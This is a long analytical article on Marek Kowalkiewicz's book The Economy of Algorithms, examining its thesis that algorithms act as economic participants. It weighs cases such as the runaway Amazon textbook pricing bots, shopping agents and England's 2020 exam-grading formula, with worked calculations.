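# Marek Kowalkiewicz's The Economy of Algorithms: Its Argument, Its Cases and Its Reception

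## The book and its central argument

*The Economy of Algorithms: AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions* (2024) is a book for general readers by Marek Kowalkiewicz, who holds a chair in digital economy at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Kowalkiewicz argues that algorithms, the sets of instructions that computers follow, now take part in the economy alongside companies and people. They buy, sell, set prices and make decisions about people, often with nobody watching. He supports this mostly with stories from the news and from his own work with businesses, and ends with nine rules for living and doing business among algorithms.

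Kowalkiewicz earned a master's degree in business information systems (2002) and a doctorate (2006) at the Poznań University of Economics. His QUT staff profile, *Professor Marek Kowalkiewicz*, lists a research fellowship at Microsoft Research Asia and several posts at the business-software company SAP, where he was founding research manager of a machine-learning lab in Singapore. In QUT's *Would you let your fridge plan your menu for the week*, he recalls looking after SAP's developer culture in Silicon Valley, which meant helping tens of thousands of engineers feel that their work was "cool". QUT appointed him in 2015, and *The Economy of Algorithms* is his first book.

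According to QUT, La Trobe University Press, in conjunction with Black Inc., publishes the book in Australasia, and Bristol University Press publishes it in Britain and the rest of the world. Both editions are dated 5 March 2024. Simon & Schuster publishes an Indian edition, which Datta (2024) reviewed for the newspaper Business Standard in *What algorithms can do*. The Warsaw publisher MT Biznes brought out a Polish translation by Katarzyna Mironowicz, Kowalkiewicz (2025), *Sterowani algorytmami* (roughly, "Steered by Algorithms"). For this edition, Kowalkiewicz updated the text, rewrote the introduction for managers, and polished each chapter with the translator and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so its passages may differ from the English.

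### Three economies and a chain of reasoning

Kowalkiewicz's argument starts from a sequence of three economies, as described by Bristol University Press (2024). The first, in the twentieth century, was an economy of corporations. The second, in the first two decades of the twenty-first, was an economy of people, or digital economy, in which the internet gave individuals a reach and an earning power that only companies had had before. The third, an economy of algorithms, is now taking shape. At the Sydney launch, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, asked Kowalkiewicz why the change had come now and not decades ago. Kowalkiewicz gave three causes, recorded in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Economy of Algorithms*: networks let algorithms reach other algorithms, people and organisations worldwide; the algorithms became sophisticated enough to run with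 little supervision; and businesses worked out how to make money from the combination.

The sequence works better as an order of arrival than as a set of periods. Corporations did not withdraw when individuals went online, and Kowalkiewicz told Walsh that digital corporations are now often more powerful than the largest governments. One of his favourite examples of algorithms interacting in a market is a runaway price war between two booksellers' programs on Amazon. It happened in 2011, in the middle of the period that the scheme assigns to people.

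From there, Kowalkiewicz argues that algorithms come to outperform people at particular tasks, in ways that people did not foresee. One of the book's cases is AlphaGo, the program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Impressed, people hand decisions over to software. As he writes in the book's introduction, *The Economy of Algorithms Is Here*, "we are giving more agency to technology". But people do not understand the software they have handed decisions to, and unintended consequences follow.

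An experiment in the first chapter illustrates the surprise. In 2021 Kowalkiewicz took a laptop running GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, to a Brisbane pub where participants in his innovation course were improvising business ideas. The challenge was to make sumo wrestling more attractive. A student proposed a moving mat, and GPT-3 proposed giving spectators gloves so that they could fight too. In the Polish edition Kowalkiewicz judges the two ideas about equally innovative and says he can see no difference between them. Walsh did see a difference, because sumo allows no punching and the gloves therefore pointed to a basic misunderstanding of the sport. When Kowalkiewicz retold the story at the launch, he credited the algorithm with the rotating stage, which in the printed version is the student's idea. The slip is small, but it suggests how easily an impressed observer can give a machine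 too much credit.

He also let GPT-3 write one paragraph of that chapter, for ten US cents, and printed it unchanged. According to the paragraph, OpenAI signed contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kowalkiewicz then writes that he found no evidence of an agreement with Amazon and doubts that there was one with Google, a direct competitor. The example illustrates the whole chain, from capability through delegation to a mistake that looks like competent prose.

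The argument's weakest step is its explanation of what goes wrong. The publisher's summary attributes the unintended consequences to algorithms being "so hard to comprehend". In the first chapter, Kowalkiewicz writes that an engineer could, with enough effort, open a twentieth-century "black box" and find the fault, whereas some of today's systems are too complex even for the people who build them. Yet the introduction opens with a formula simple enough for him to explain in a paragraph. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used it to calculate grades after the pandemic stopped the exams, and school-leavers in London protested against it in August 2020. Its designers had failed to grasp how it would affect a strong student at a school with weak past results. Kowalkiewicz's own diagnosis of such failures, that organisations "put too much power in the virtual hands of an imperfect algorithm",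 applies to simple software as well as complex software. Opacity makes these failures worse and harder to trace, but they can happen without it.

### Algorithm, AI, digital minion

Kowalkiewicz defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem or performing a computation, or more loosely as "a recipe that a computer follows". People can follow algorithms too, such as a grandmother's apple-pie recipe. His classical example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which he uses to find the largest square tiles that exactly cover a floor measuring 612 by 2006 centimetres. Dividing 2006 by 612 leaves a remainder of 170, and dividing 612 by 170 leaves 102. Continuing to divide each divisor by its remainder leaves 68, then 34, then nothing. The last divisor, 34, is the side of the tile in centimetres, so the floor takes 18 tiles one way and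 59 the other.

That procedure is clearly not an agent. The book also calls GPT-3 an algorithm, although, according to a footnote in the Polish edition, everything such a model produces is a guess at the most probable output. In *Aggravated by "algorithms"*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) objects to stretching the word this way. He points out that, until recently, an algorithm was a defined procedure guaranteed to give a correct answer to a suitable problem, given enough time. People now use the term for the obscure workings of complex models but keep the old connotation of precision. Quiggin is not writing about Kowalkiewicz, but his complaint applies to the book. The broad definition is useful because it lets Kowalkiewicz treat a two-line pricing rule and a language model as the same sort of market participant, but it also means that evidence about one kind of software can pass for evidence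 about another.

"All AI is made up of algorithms", Kowalkiewicz told QUT, but not all algorithms have the "independent thinking" ability that makes them AI. At the launch he gave a different definition, which he used to hate, that AI is a moving target, the name for whatever computing is about to do next. Much of what he taught as AI twenty years ago now counts as ordinary algorithms and data structures. This is part of his answer to Walsh's suggestion that the book should have been called *The Economy of AI*. The programs in the Amazon price war were very simple but still had large effects.

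A digital minion is an autonomous algorithm that can do jobs for people, especially repetitive and dull ones. The name comes from the eager helpers in the animated films, and Kowalkiewicz prefers it to "computer overlords". The name also carries a warning. In a talk in Sydney, he said that if you tell the minions to build a house and then leave to get a coffee, you come back to a fire. He uses the term loosely, and in the same talk he called it simply another word for algorithms.

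### Where the idea came from

Others were already talking of an "algorithmic economy" by about 2016. In TechRadar's *Forget big data*, Peter Sondergaard of the research firm Gartner called data "inherently dumb" and said the value lay in algorithms, because they define action. Sean Owen of the software company Cloudera said the algorithmic economy consisted of the businesses best at building products that improve as people use them. This describes an economy of companies with good software, and Owen, unlike Sondergaard, thought their advantage lay in the data. But Owen also said that programs already traded with one another in financial markets, and he imagined a household boiler negotiating a time and a price with the gas and electricity suppliers. The boiler resembles the self-stocking refrigerator that Kowalkiewicz made his emblem.

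Kowalkiewicz's own phrase, "economy of algorithms", was in print by 14 January 2019, when Towards Data Science published *Why you should care about the rising economy of algorithms*. He very probably wrote the essay. It also describes a case he later used in the book, of a Reddit user who confessed to having automated his job and spent about six years "doing nothing". In 2020 he and four co-authors published "When algorithms go shopping", a conference paper on business models for "highly autonomous consumer buying agents".

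In the introduction, Kowalkiewicz describes realising, as he watched the exam protests, that algorithms were no longer just sets of instructions. He told the UNSW Centre for Ideas that the protesters had at first baffled him ("It's a piece of code, right?"). Until very recently, he said, he had thought of the economy as made up of corporations and people, and his technical background made it very hard to put sets of instructions in the same category. He changed his mind because algorithms were gaining so much agency that "we need to have a new language to talk about them". But the protests took place nineteen months after the 2019 essay, so they probably sharpened a view he had been forming for some time.

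Scholars had noticed the same lack of words for what algorithms do. Carrigan, in *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality*, quotes the media researcher Taina Bucher on a controversy over Facebook in which people, lacking those words, attributed bias sometimes to the algorithm and sometimes to the humans involved. Kowalkiewicz proposes a separate category, which he thinks is better than comparing software to humans. His label for it, "minion", is odd because it also compares software to a human, a small person who serves a master.

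### Can a minion be an economic actor?

A minion serves an owner, while an economic actor makes choices that affect a market. A company's purchasing officer does both every day, but evidence that software serves its owner is not evidence that it makes such choices. Discussions of algorithmic agency tend to conflate three separate claims: that software acts without step-by-step instruction from a person, that its choices move markets, and that it has interests of its own.

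Kowalkiewicz asserts the claim about instruction outright. He contrasts tax software, which nobody expects to file a return unprompted, with NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover receives regular directions from Earth but must also make its own decisions, because a signal can take twenty minutes to arrive. He considers it an agent because it has that degree of independence, and describes it as "acting on our behalf". He supports the claim about markets with cases of software that trades, shops and sets prices. He wants humans to stay in the loop and be able to switch the software off. He does not claim, in the introduction or at the launch, that software wants anything, though his wording sometimes implies it, as when he writes in the introduction of algorithms that "dream up" products and have "tried to break up marriages".

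Software can also have market power with little autonomy. In the Amazon price war, each program only multiplied the other seller's price by a fixed number. No person approved the individual prices, which reached millions of dollars, but the programs followed their instructions exactly. The case is good evidence that unattended software can set a price, but it shows independence only in the limited sense that the owners were not watching.

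A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that the owner is the real actor. Porchlight Books' *Against Platforms* puts this bluntly: every line of code has an author, "every author has a manager, and every manager has a bottom line". The exam affair supports this view. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed "mutant" algorithms, but as Walsh said at the launch, the algorithm had done exactly what it was specified to do. Blaming the software helped the people who had specified it, and a new category for algorithms is likewise useful to owners who want to avoid responsibility. In his conversation with Kowalkiewicz, Walsh also raised the Air Canada case, which is not in the book. The airline's chatbot had misinformed customers about bereavement fares, and the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate entity whose statements did not bind the company. Kowalkiewicz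 agreed that the chatbot was obviously a piece of software that the business had released, but added that such relationships need clarifying.

One reply is that agency does not require intention. Krasmann writes in *Agency* (2025) that to have agency is to make a difference, which takes neither consciousness nor motives. She treats agency as something that happens between people and things, not as a property of either. On this view, the owner and the algorithm can both have a part in setting a price, since the owner chose the rule and the rule determined this price at this moment. She also insists that the machines remain human-made and that people can switch them off.

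The reply defines agency so broadly that a power grid has it, as did the punched-card loom that Joseph-Marie Jacquard patented in 1804, so the concept can no longer distinguish a new kind of economy. A narrower feature of Kowalkiewicz's cases does distinguish it. No person approves the individual choice, yet others in the market have to respond to it. If a household's refrigerator orders the butter, a dairy that wants the sale must satisfy the refrigerator's selection rule, whoever owns the appliance. Kowalkiewicz calls such a sale B2A2C (business to algorithm to consumer). On this reading the thesis holds in a modest form, in which software acts as a delegate in the market and whoever did the delegating is responsible.

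### Plan of the book and its readers

The book has an introduction, three parts of three chapters each, and a conclusion. Part 1, "How Did We Get Here?", begins with the history of algorithms in "The March of the Algorithms", followed by "New Agents Enter the Economy" and "New Digital Frontiers" (titled "When Machines Go Shopping" in the Polish edition). The chapters of Part 2, "How Algorithms Affect Us All", are "How Do You Advertise to a Fridge?", "Can an Algorithm Take Your Job?" and "Do Algorithms Dream of Electric Sheep?" Part 3 presents the nine rules in "Be the Minion Master", "Be Relentlessly Curious" and "Be Boldly Optimistic", whose subtitles (revenue automation, continuous evolution, relationship saturation) use the language of business strategy. Kowalkiewicz writes in the introduction that as algorithms gain agency "we need to ensure we do not lose ours", but the conclusion, "Human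 Agency", is three pages long in the Bristol edition, compared with 53 pages for the chapters of rules.

The publisher and the author describe the audience differently. The readership statement in the bookseller Hive's listing for Kowalkiewicz's *The Economy of Algorithms* (2024) puts an informed general public, including students, first. It then lists academics in fields ranging from management to critical algorithm studies, followed by "reflective practitioners" who have begun to question the social effects of their work, and it mentions activism among technology workers. One Australian library catalogue files the Bristol University Press ebook under "Professional and scholarly". Kowalkiewicz told QUT that he had written for "curious people", not AI experts, and that he hoped every teacher would read the book to understand the world their pupils will live in. He estimates that two-thirds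 of it is for general audiences and the last third is for people interested in business or in being conscious consumers. The Polish introduction is aimed much more at business. It addresses chief executives, team leaders and owners of one-person firms, and promises that companies that learn to work wisely with algorithms will dominate their industries.

Policymakers appear on neither list, although Kowalkiewicz has written about public administration, including a 2019 paper on government services that citizens need not apply for. In the English introduction, he describes government departments as organisations he has worked with and as users of algorithms who often do not know how to use them. Some of the book's questions do concern policy. One, in the blurb reproduced by the State Library of Queensland, is where algorithmic help turns into surveillance. At the launch, he wondered whether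 society should stop people from using shopping bots or give everyone the same bots. Walsh pressed him on how people can keep their agency when a few very large companies control the algorithms. Kowalkiewicz said that he was putting his hope in public institutions, which he expects to develop global rules strong enough to override those companies. Five or six years earlier, he had found the US Congress's questioning of Mark Zuckerberg "absolutely ridiculous", but he thought that legislators had improved since. By his own account, the book instead emphasises that problems happen only if people give up their own agency.

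## Algorithms that buy, sell and set prices

### Masks, sneakers and B2A2C

In 2020 Kowalkiewicz tried to buy Covid masks online, but they went out of stock in the seconds between his order and his payment. Datta, who retells the story from the book, says that game consoles, fashionable sneakers and airline seats sell out in the same way because many people use algorithms to shop for them at the same time. That is plausible, but a sold-out page doesn't show whether bots or people bought the stock, and many people wanted masks in 2020.

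Kowalkiewicz then hired an algorithm of his own, as he told QUT that year. It visited the website of the clothing maker Bonds every five minutes and was set to alert him when the message "sorry, sold out" disappeared from the page for cotton masks. Bonds had put the message inside the product photo, so he needed a program that could analyse images. When Bonds restocked with four million masks, he had eight in his shopping cart within five minutes. But Bonds had also added a new page selling the masks in packs of three. The program did not detect it, so he missed a saving of about $20. He noted that the same oversight could be expensive on an order of several hundred masks.

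The program had followed its instructions, which covered one picture on one page, but a person browsing the site might have noticed the cheaper packs. The case is modest evidence that algorithms are economic actors, since the software's job was to raise an alert, and Kowalkiewicz had already decided what to buy and from whom.

The story leads into B2A2C, a sale in which an offer has to get through the buyer's software before it reaches the buyer. In QUT's description, the algorithm "quasi becomes the customer" and the human supervises. Kowalkiewicz's everyday example is a flight booked through a price-comparison site, so the category is very wide. A comparison site sorts the offers and leaves the choice to the traveller, whereas other programs also make the purchase. Kowalkiewicz and his colleagues accounted for this difference by sorting software buying agents into nine classes, based on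 how complex the task is and how much of it the software automates. He also told QUT that only one in 20 users of smart assistants shopped with them. Datta goes much further than this figure supports when he summarizes the book as saying that B2A2C has replaced the ordinary sale.

Resale bots come closer to doing the buying themselves. At the Sydney launch, recorded by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Kowalkiewicz showed a 2022 video by a YouTuber called Botter Boy Nova, who buys sports shoes that are in short supply and resells them. About two dozen bots try to buy the shoes at the same time. They cannot solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, so they pass it to Nova. Nova solves it, the bots carry on, and two of them get the shoes. Datta also reports, from the book, that the bots pass the test to the reseller, but Datta does not name the reseller.

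Nova set the bots to work, and the shoes and the profit were his, although Kowalkiewicz likes to joke that the bots "hire" the human. Breen's *The Rise of Digital Minions and How Algorithms Are Complicating Everyday Life* reports similar wording from Kowalkiewicz's talk at AUSCERT, a cybersecurity conference. Kowalkiewicz also showed a website where anyone can rent such bots for half an hour or a week, which he called a temp agency for bots.

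The hand-back shows why the shop's defence fails. A CAPTCHA checks only that a person is present at one moment, so the shop can't tell who did the rest of the shopping. The number of shoes is fixed, so every pair a bot secures is one that another customer does not get. If everyone had a bot, there would be no more shoes, and success would depend on the speed and quality of each bot. Kowalkiewicz made a similar point when he told QUT that "digitally savvy" people stood a better chance because they could write their own.

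### The refrigerator that picks the butter

The title of chapter 4, "How Do You Advertise to a Fridge?", comes from a question Kowalkiewicz's mother asked when he told her about refrigerators that restock themselves and decide whether to buy beer or milk. At the launch, he answered that companies already advertise to algorithms. They work out how Google ranks web pages, then change their own pages to move up the results. He compared this with behavioural marketing aimed at people and said it came close to an attack on the algorithm.

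In the book's introduction, Kowalkiewicz promises to explore how algorithms "keep our fridges full", and he insists that the book's stories are happening now. Yet in his 2024 interview with QUT, he was still predicting that a refrigerator would "soon" anticipate what a household wants from its tastes and the season, plan the week's meals and order the groceries. He also expected his coffee machine to order its own beans, which a drone would deliver. With no record of purchases to examine, the case is a thought experiment about who gives the machine its instructions.

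Before a refrigerator can reorder butter that is running low, somebody has to specify a brand or a price limit, and a shop. The household can do this, but many people never change the settings on an appliance, which leaves the choice to the manufacturer. Datta raises the possibility of a refrigerator programmed to buy only one brand, or only from one online shop, and points out that Amazon and Google have both paid fines for using algorithms to steer consumers towards their own products and services.

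The refrigerator could make the market for butter more or less competitive, depending on the rule it follows when it buys. If it buys the cheapest salted butter within reach, dairies have to compete on price, and television advertisements for familiar brands become much less useful. If the refrigerator's manufacturer sells the default position, dairies compete for the manufacturer's favour instead, and the household may never learn that they did. The refrigerator might not carry out the preferences of the household that legally owns it.

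AACSB, which accredits business schools, addresses the same problem in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Customer* (2026), which uses the term "Shopper Schism" for the split between the humans who decide what they need and the algorithms that buy it. It calls the nonhuman buyers "impervious to traditional marketing tactics". They may be, but researchers at Columbia University used a simulation called ACES and found that AI shopping agents respond to other kinds of persuasion. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that in 25% of cases a single revision to a product's listing significantly increased its market share. Omar Besbes, one of the researchers, said that sellers may need to optimise their listings for algorithmic buyers and that platforms might charge for the adjustments. Differences between agents could also concentrate demand on a few products or brands.

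These results support Kowalkiewicz's comparison with search engines. A dairy that wants to sell to the refrigerator would rewrite its product description until the software picked it more often, and might pay the platform for help. The British innovation charity Nesta is worried about the refrigerator advertising to its owner instead, and warns that smart appliances could turn the most private parts of the home into "constant commercial zones". British restrictions on advertising unhealthy food would apply to paid advertisements on a refrigerator's screen, but companies could still promote whole brands there.

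### What shopping agents could buy in late 2026

Part of the forecast has come true, though outside the kitchen. Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, reports that Google's "Buy for Me" feature automatically buys a product once it meets the price and brand conditions the user is tracking. According to Chen, Google has been rolling it out in the United States since November 2025, in Search and in the app for its AI model Gemini. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes how an AI agent in a British trial paid for nine pizzas directly from a bank account in November 2026.

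The e-commerce company Shopify has been more cautious. Its new checkout lets an agent search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare the purchase, but the buyer has to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026). This approval step is the difference from Google's feature that matters for Kowalkiewicz's thesis. As Chen describes Google's feature, a person accepts the conditions in advance and the software chooses when to buy.

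Google's version resembles the butter case in that software completes a sale that nobody confirms at the time. But it is much narrower, because the user has already chosen the product to track and set the brand and price, while Kowalkiewicz's refrigerator would predict what the household would want.

Lack of permission limits AI shopping agents as much as lack of capability. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers are split over how far to let agents into their sites, and that Amazon blocks outside agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) also reports that some retailers accept agents while Amazon and others block them. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (2026) describes European research in which people seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most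 were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

Amazon's policy complicates the B2A2C scheme, which puts one algorithm between the business and the consumer. A household's agent can compare butter only among the shops that allow it in. A retailer that blocks outside agents still controls what its customers see, whatever the household has told its agent to do.

### The $23 million textbook

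Unlike the shopping cases, where somebody wanted the goods, the textbook case involved two programs that raised a book's price for weeks without needing a buyer. Kowalkiewicz has kept telling the story in his talks, but he told the launch audience that it is also "in the book".

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones. The seller profnath wanted $1,730,045.91 for one of the new copies. The other seller, bordeebook, wanted $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen wrote the first-hand account in a blog post, "Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies", which *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)* reprints in part.

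Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Bordeebook then set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's, a figure Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes from the post. At the launch, Kowalkiewicz rounded the multipliers to 99% and 127%.

Applying the exact rules to the first pair of prices gives the following, to the nearest dollar:

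| Round | profnath (0.9983 × bordeebook's last price) | bordeebook (1.270589 × profnath's new price) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |

The calculation matches what Eisen saw. When he looked again the next day, both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart, as calculated for the point after profnath's move in round 2. By that evening bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, less than a dollar from the calculated figure.

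The price grew because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one. Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so the price rose nearly 27% a round and doubled about every three days. Ten rounds from the first prices in the table bring it to within about $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the same climb takes about 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks. Profnath's multiplier of 0.9983 was so close to one that the price would have held steady or fallen only if bordeebook had charged no more than about 0.17% above profnath's price.

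Profnath was undercutting its rival in the usual way, while bordeebook was deliberately charging more. Kowalkiewicz calls this a price war and Breen describes the bots as trying to outbid each other, but neither description quite fits, because a price war normally pushes prices down and sellers do not bid. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook could buy profnath's copy and send it on, and the extra 27% would cover the cost and leave a profit. Its many customer ratings might persuade buyers to trust it and pay more. Kowalkiewicz repeats this explanation as his own belief, but it remains a guess about the seller's motives.

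The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates the peak to 18 April, when profnath noticed the price. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program then set its own at $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. AskWoody found bordeebook's copy still on sale for $976.98 on 26 April, when it was the only new copy listed.

The owners were two booksellers using ordinary tools. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers could use third-party software to keep their prices at a set level relative to a rival's, such as always $1 below. Each bookseller's rule made sense as long as the other's price stayed fixed. Nobody had written an instruction to charge $23 million, and reading either rule alone would not have revealed the danger. Of the four cases, this one gives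 the best argument for studying algorithms as participants in a market, because the result came from how the two rules interacted. The owners are still responsible, since either could have prevented this by setting a maximum price.

The programs affected the market less than one would expect from the price. Kowalkiewicz described profnath and bordeebook as the only sellers, but that was true only of new copies. Anyone who wanted to read the book could have bought a used one for $35.54.

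### "Google buys Apple"

The booksellers' programs responded only to each other's prices, but trading programs can also respond to news. Datta retells an example from the book. In his version, the New York Stock Exchange was testing a new messaging system when an absurd test message, "Google buys Apple!", accidentally appeared on traders' screens. The exchange deleted it within seconds, but by then algorithms had traded several million worth of Apple stock.

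The sender was a news agency, Dow Jones Newswires, which published the headlines between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. New York time on 10 October 2017. In a statement quoted in iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple*, the company said it had published them accidentally "as part of a technology test". The message stayed up for about two minutes. Datta is therefore right about the test, but wrong about who ran it and for how long the message was visible. The mistakes could be Datta's or come from the book. In addition, Apple's shares trade on Nasdaq, a rival of the New York exchange.

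The story was hard to believe. AppleInsider's *Dow Jones blames technical error for news claiming Google would buy Apple* notes that it had Google saying "yay" and paying $9 billion for Apple, which had more than $260 billion in cash. The case is attractive as an illustration because a program that looked only for two company names and the word "buys" might have placed an order, while a human trader who read past the headline would probably have dismissed the story.

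There is little evidence that programs did so. According to AppleInsider, Apple's price rose from $155.98 to $156.47 between 9:30 and 9:40, an increase of about 0.3%, and later fell to $155.22 before recovering. That window begins when American stock markets open, a time when prices usually fluctuate, and includes four minutes of trading before the first false headline. PYMNTS reported a brief peak of $158, which would be a rise of about 1.3%, and suggested that some trading algorithms might have reacted. InsideHook's *Google Buying Apple for $9 Billion?* (2017) gave the same peak and stated as a fact that high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, had responded to the headlines, but it did not name any.

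City AM's *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple*, however, described Apple's shares as "mostly unmoved", and Finextra's *Fake news* said it was unclear whether the error had affected share prices. The several million in Datta's account does not settle the matter either, because Apple shares worth billions of dollars change hands on an ordinary day, and trades of that size in two minutes would be normal without any news. To show that software had acted on the message, someone would have to identify a program that bought because of it. Without one, there is no way to say what the software's instructions were or who owned it, and the case is much weaker evidence than the textbook, where the rules can be worked out from the prices to six decimal places.

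## Automated work, automated decisions and the nine rules

### The engineer and the hotel employee

Shopping bots benefit whoever runs them. When an employee writes software that does their paid job, it is less obvious whether the benefit belongs to the employee or the employer.

The engineer who confessed on Reddit in 2016 called himself FiletOfFish1066. According to Towards Data Science, he estimated that he had done roughly 50 hours of "real work" in about six years, while a full-time job would have taken more than 11,000. Datta, who retells the case from the book, adds that the engineer played games while his programs ran, received many good performance reviews and lost his job when the company found out. In Datta's telling, an employee in a hotel chain's IT department did the same and was promoted for saving millions. Kowalkiewicz thinks the engineer's company should have promoted him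 too.

The evidence for the first story is one anonymous post, which seems to have disappeared, and the press reports that repeated it. Even if the story is true, the two employees did not do quite the same thing. The hotel chain got the millions, whereas the engineer kept the time he saved. His employer could fairly complain that it had paid him for six years under a false belief about how he did the job, and that it depended on programs that perhaps nobody else could repair. But it received the work it had agreed to pay for, and its managers kept praising that work.

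If he had spoken up after the first year, the company could have saved five years of salary, but he had no assurance of getting any of it. After the dismissal, any colleague with a similar program had good reason to keep quiet. This is the best argument for Kowalkiewicz's verdict, though it concerns the firm's interest more than fairness to the engineer. The argument also works only on a small scale, because if twenty clerks each automate their own jobs, the firm can't promote them all.

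A family-owned steel fabricator north of Brisbane offers a better model. Kowalkiewicz described it at the launch recorded by the UNSW Centre for Ideas. The company's managing director bought laser scanners, augmented-reality headsets and plasma-cutting robots, dismissed nobody, and encouraged the welders to learn digital design and software development. Kowalkiewicz said they became great designers because they understood the material, but he did not say whether their pay rose.

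In the #HustleGPT challenge, people act on the software's instructions. In March 2023 the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told ChatGPT that it had $100 to multiply as fast as it legally could, and that he would do what it said, except for manual labour. (Datta wrongly gives the stake as $100,000.) Others copied him. Kowalkiewicz reports that 20 of 145 such ventures had earned at least a dollar after a week. After 60 days there were 275 ventures, but only 23 were earning anything. At the launch, Kowalkiewicz said that the challenge had collapsed at about the time the book went to print. In the Polish edition he denies that it failed, because companies now routinely use AI to generate business ideas. That may be so, but most of these ventures earned nothing. Participants could stop following ChatGPT's instructions whenever they liked, but England's school-leavers had no such choice in 2020.

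### How England calculated its exam grades

A levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18 to get into university. When the pandemic stopped them, Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils. Teachers would have given the top grade, A*, to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% in 2019. The government wanted results to follow the pattern of other years, and research suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades. In most classes, Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced their grades with calculated ones.

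Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the central formula. For each school, subject and grade, it is

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's past pupils who achieved that grade or better. The terms p and q adjust for the ability of the group, as measured by GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. With those GCSE results, p is the share of past pupils who would have reached the grade if the school had performed like the national average, and q is the same figure for this year's pupils. The factor r shrinks the adjustment when some pupils' GCSE records are missing. P is then the share of this year's pupils who get the grade or better, and the teachers' ranking determines who they are.

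In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*. This year's group had slightly better GCSE results (q = 6.5%, p = 5.2%), and r was 0.89. P is therefore 7.9%, or 2.8 of the school's 35 pupils, so the top three in the ranking get an A*.

Now take a weaker school with 25 pupils in a subject. Of the 75 who took it there over the past three years, none got an A* and three got an A. This year's group resembles the earlier ones except that one pupil, whom the teachers rank first and expect to get an A*, has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally and takes the place of a pupil from the fifth tenth. In the national table that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth get an A* and 78.6% get at least an A. For the fifth tenth, the figures are 0.5% and 6.7%. Divided among 25 pupils and with no records missing, the difference gives:

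| Grade or better | Past share (c) | Adjustment (q − p) | Predicted share (P) | Pupils out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.4 points | 1.4% | 0.36, so none |
| A | 4% | +2.9 points | 6.9% | 1.72, so two |

The strong pupil and the pupil ranked second both get an A. The strong pupil's GCSE results have raised the number of As at the school from one to two, which helps her classmate but leaves her a grade short. A final step moved the grade boundaries nationally and might have raised her grade, since she is so close to the boundary, but nobody looked at her work at any stage.

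Datta wrongly writes that the algorithm kept each school's average grade the same as in 2019. The calculation drew on up to three years of results, worked grade by grade, and allowed for a stronger or weaker group of pupils. Kowalkiewicz's account in the Polish edition is more accurate, but he overstates when he writes that if nobody at a school had got the top grade in mathematics in three years, no pupil there could get it now. In the example above, two pupils from the top tenth would have raised the expected number of A*s to 0.71, and the school would have received one.

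The calculation lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had given: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised about 2.2%. These are shares of the 718,276 grades. Kowalkiewicz describes them as shares of pupils, but most pupils take three subjects.

Small classes largely escaped the statistical model, because no such model can predict the results of a handful of pupils. Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for the smallest groups and gave them extra weight in groups of up to about 15. This depended on class size in each subject, not on school size. In Latin, where 72% of schools and colleges had very small groups, the share of A*s ended up 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. Independent schools' share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points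 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges.

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments to teachers' grades were similar across social groups, and that at A and A* they were larger for better-off pupils. These averages are compatible with the protesters' complaint, because a method can treat groups alike and still give too low a grade to a pupil who is much stronger than her school's past pupils. Such pupils are rare, so they barely affect an average.

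In tests on 2019 data, the method placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding groups of fewer than ten. But the tests assumed that teachers had ranked every pupil correctly, and a university place can depend on a single grade. Kowalkiewicz says about 15,000 pupils lost a place on their chosen course. In a normal year, as Walsh pointed out at the launch, a pupil could ask for another examiner to re-mark the paper, but this was impossible in 2020 because pupils had not sat the exams.

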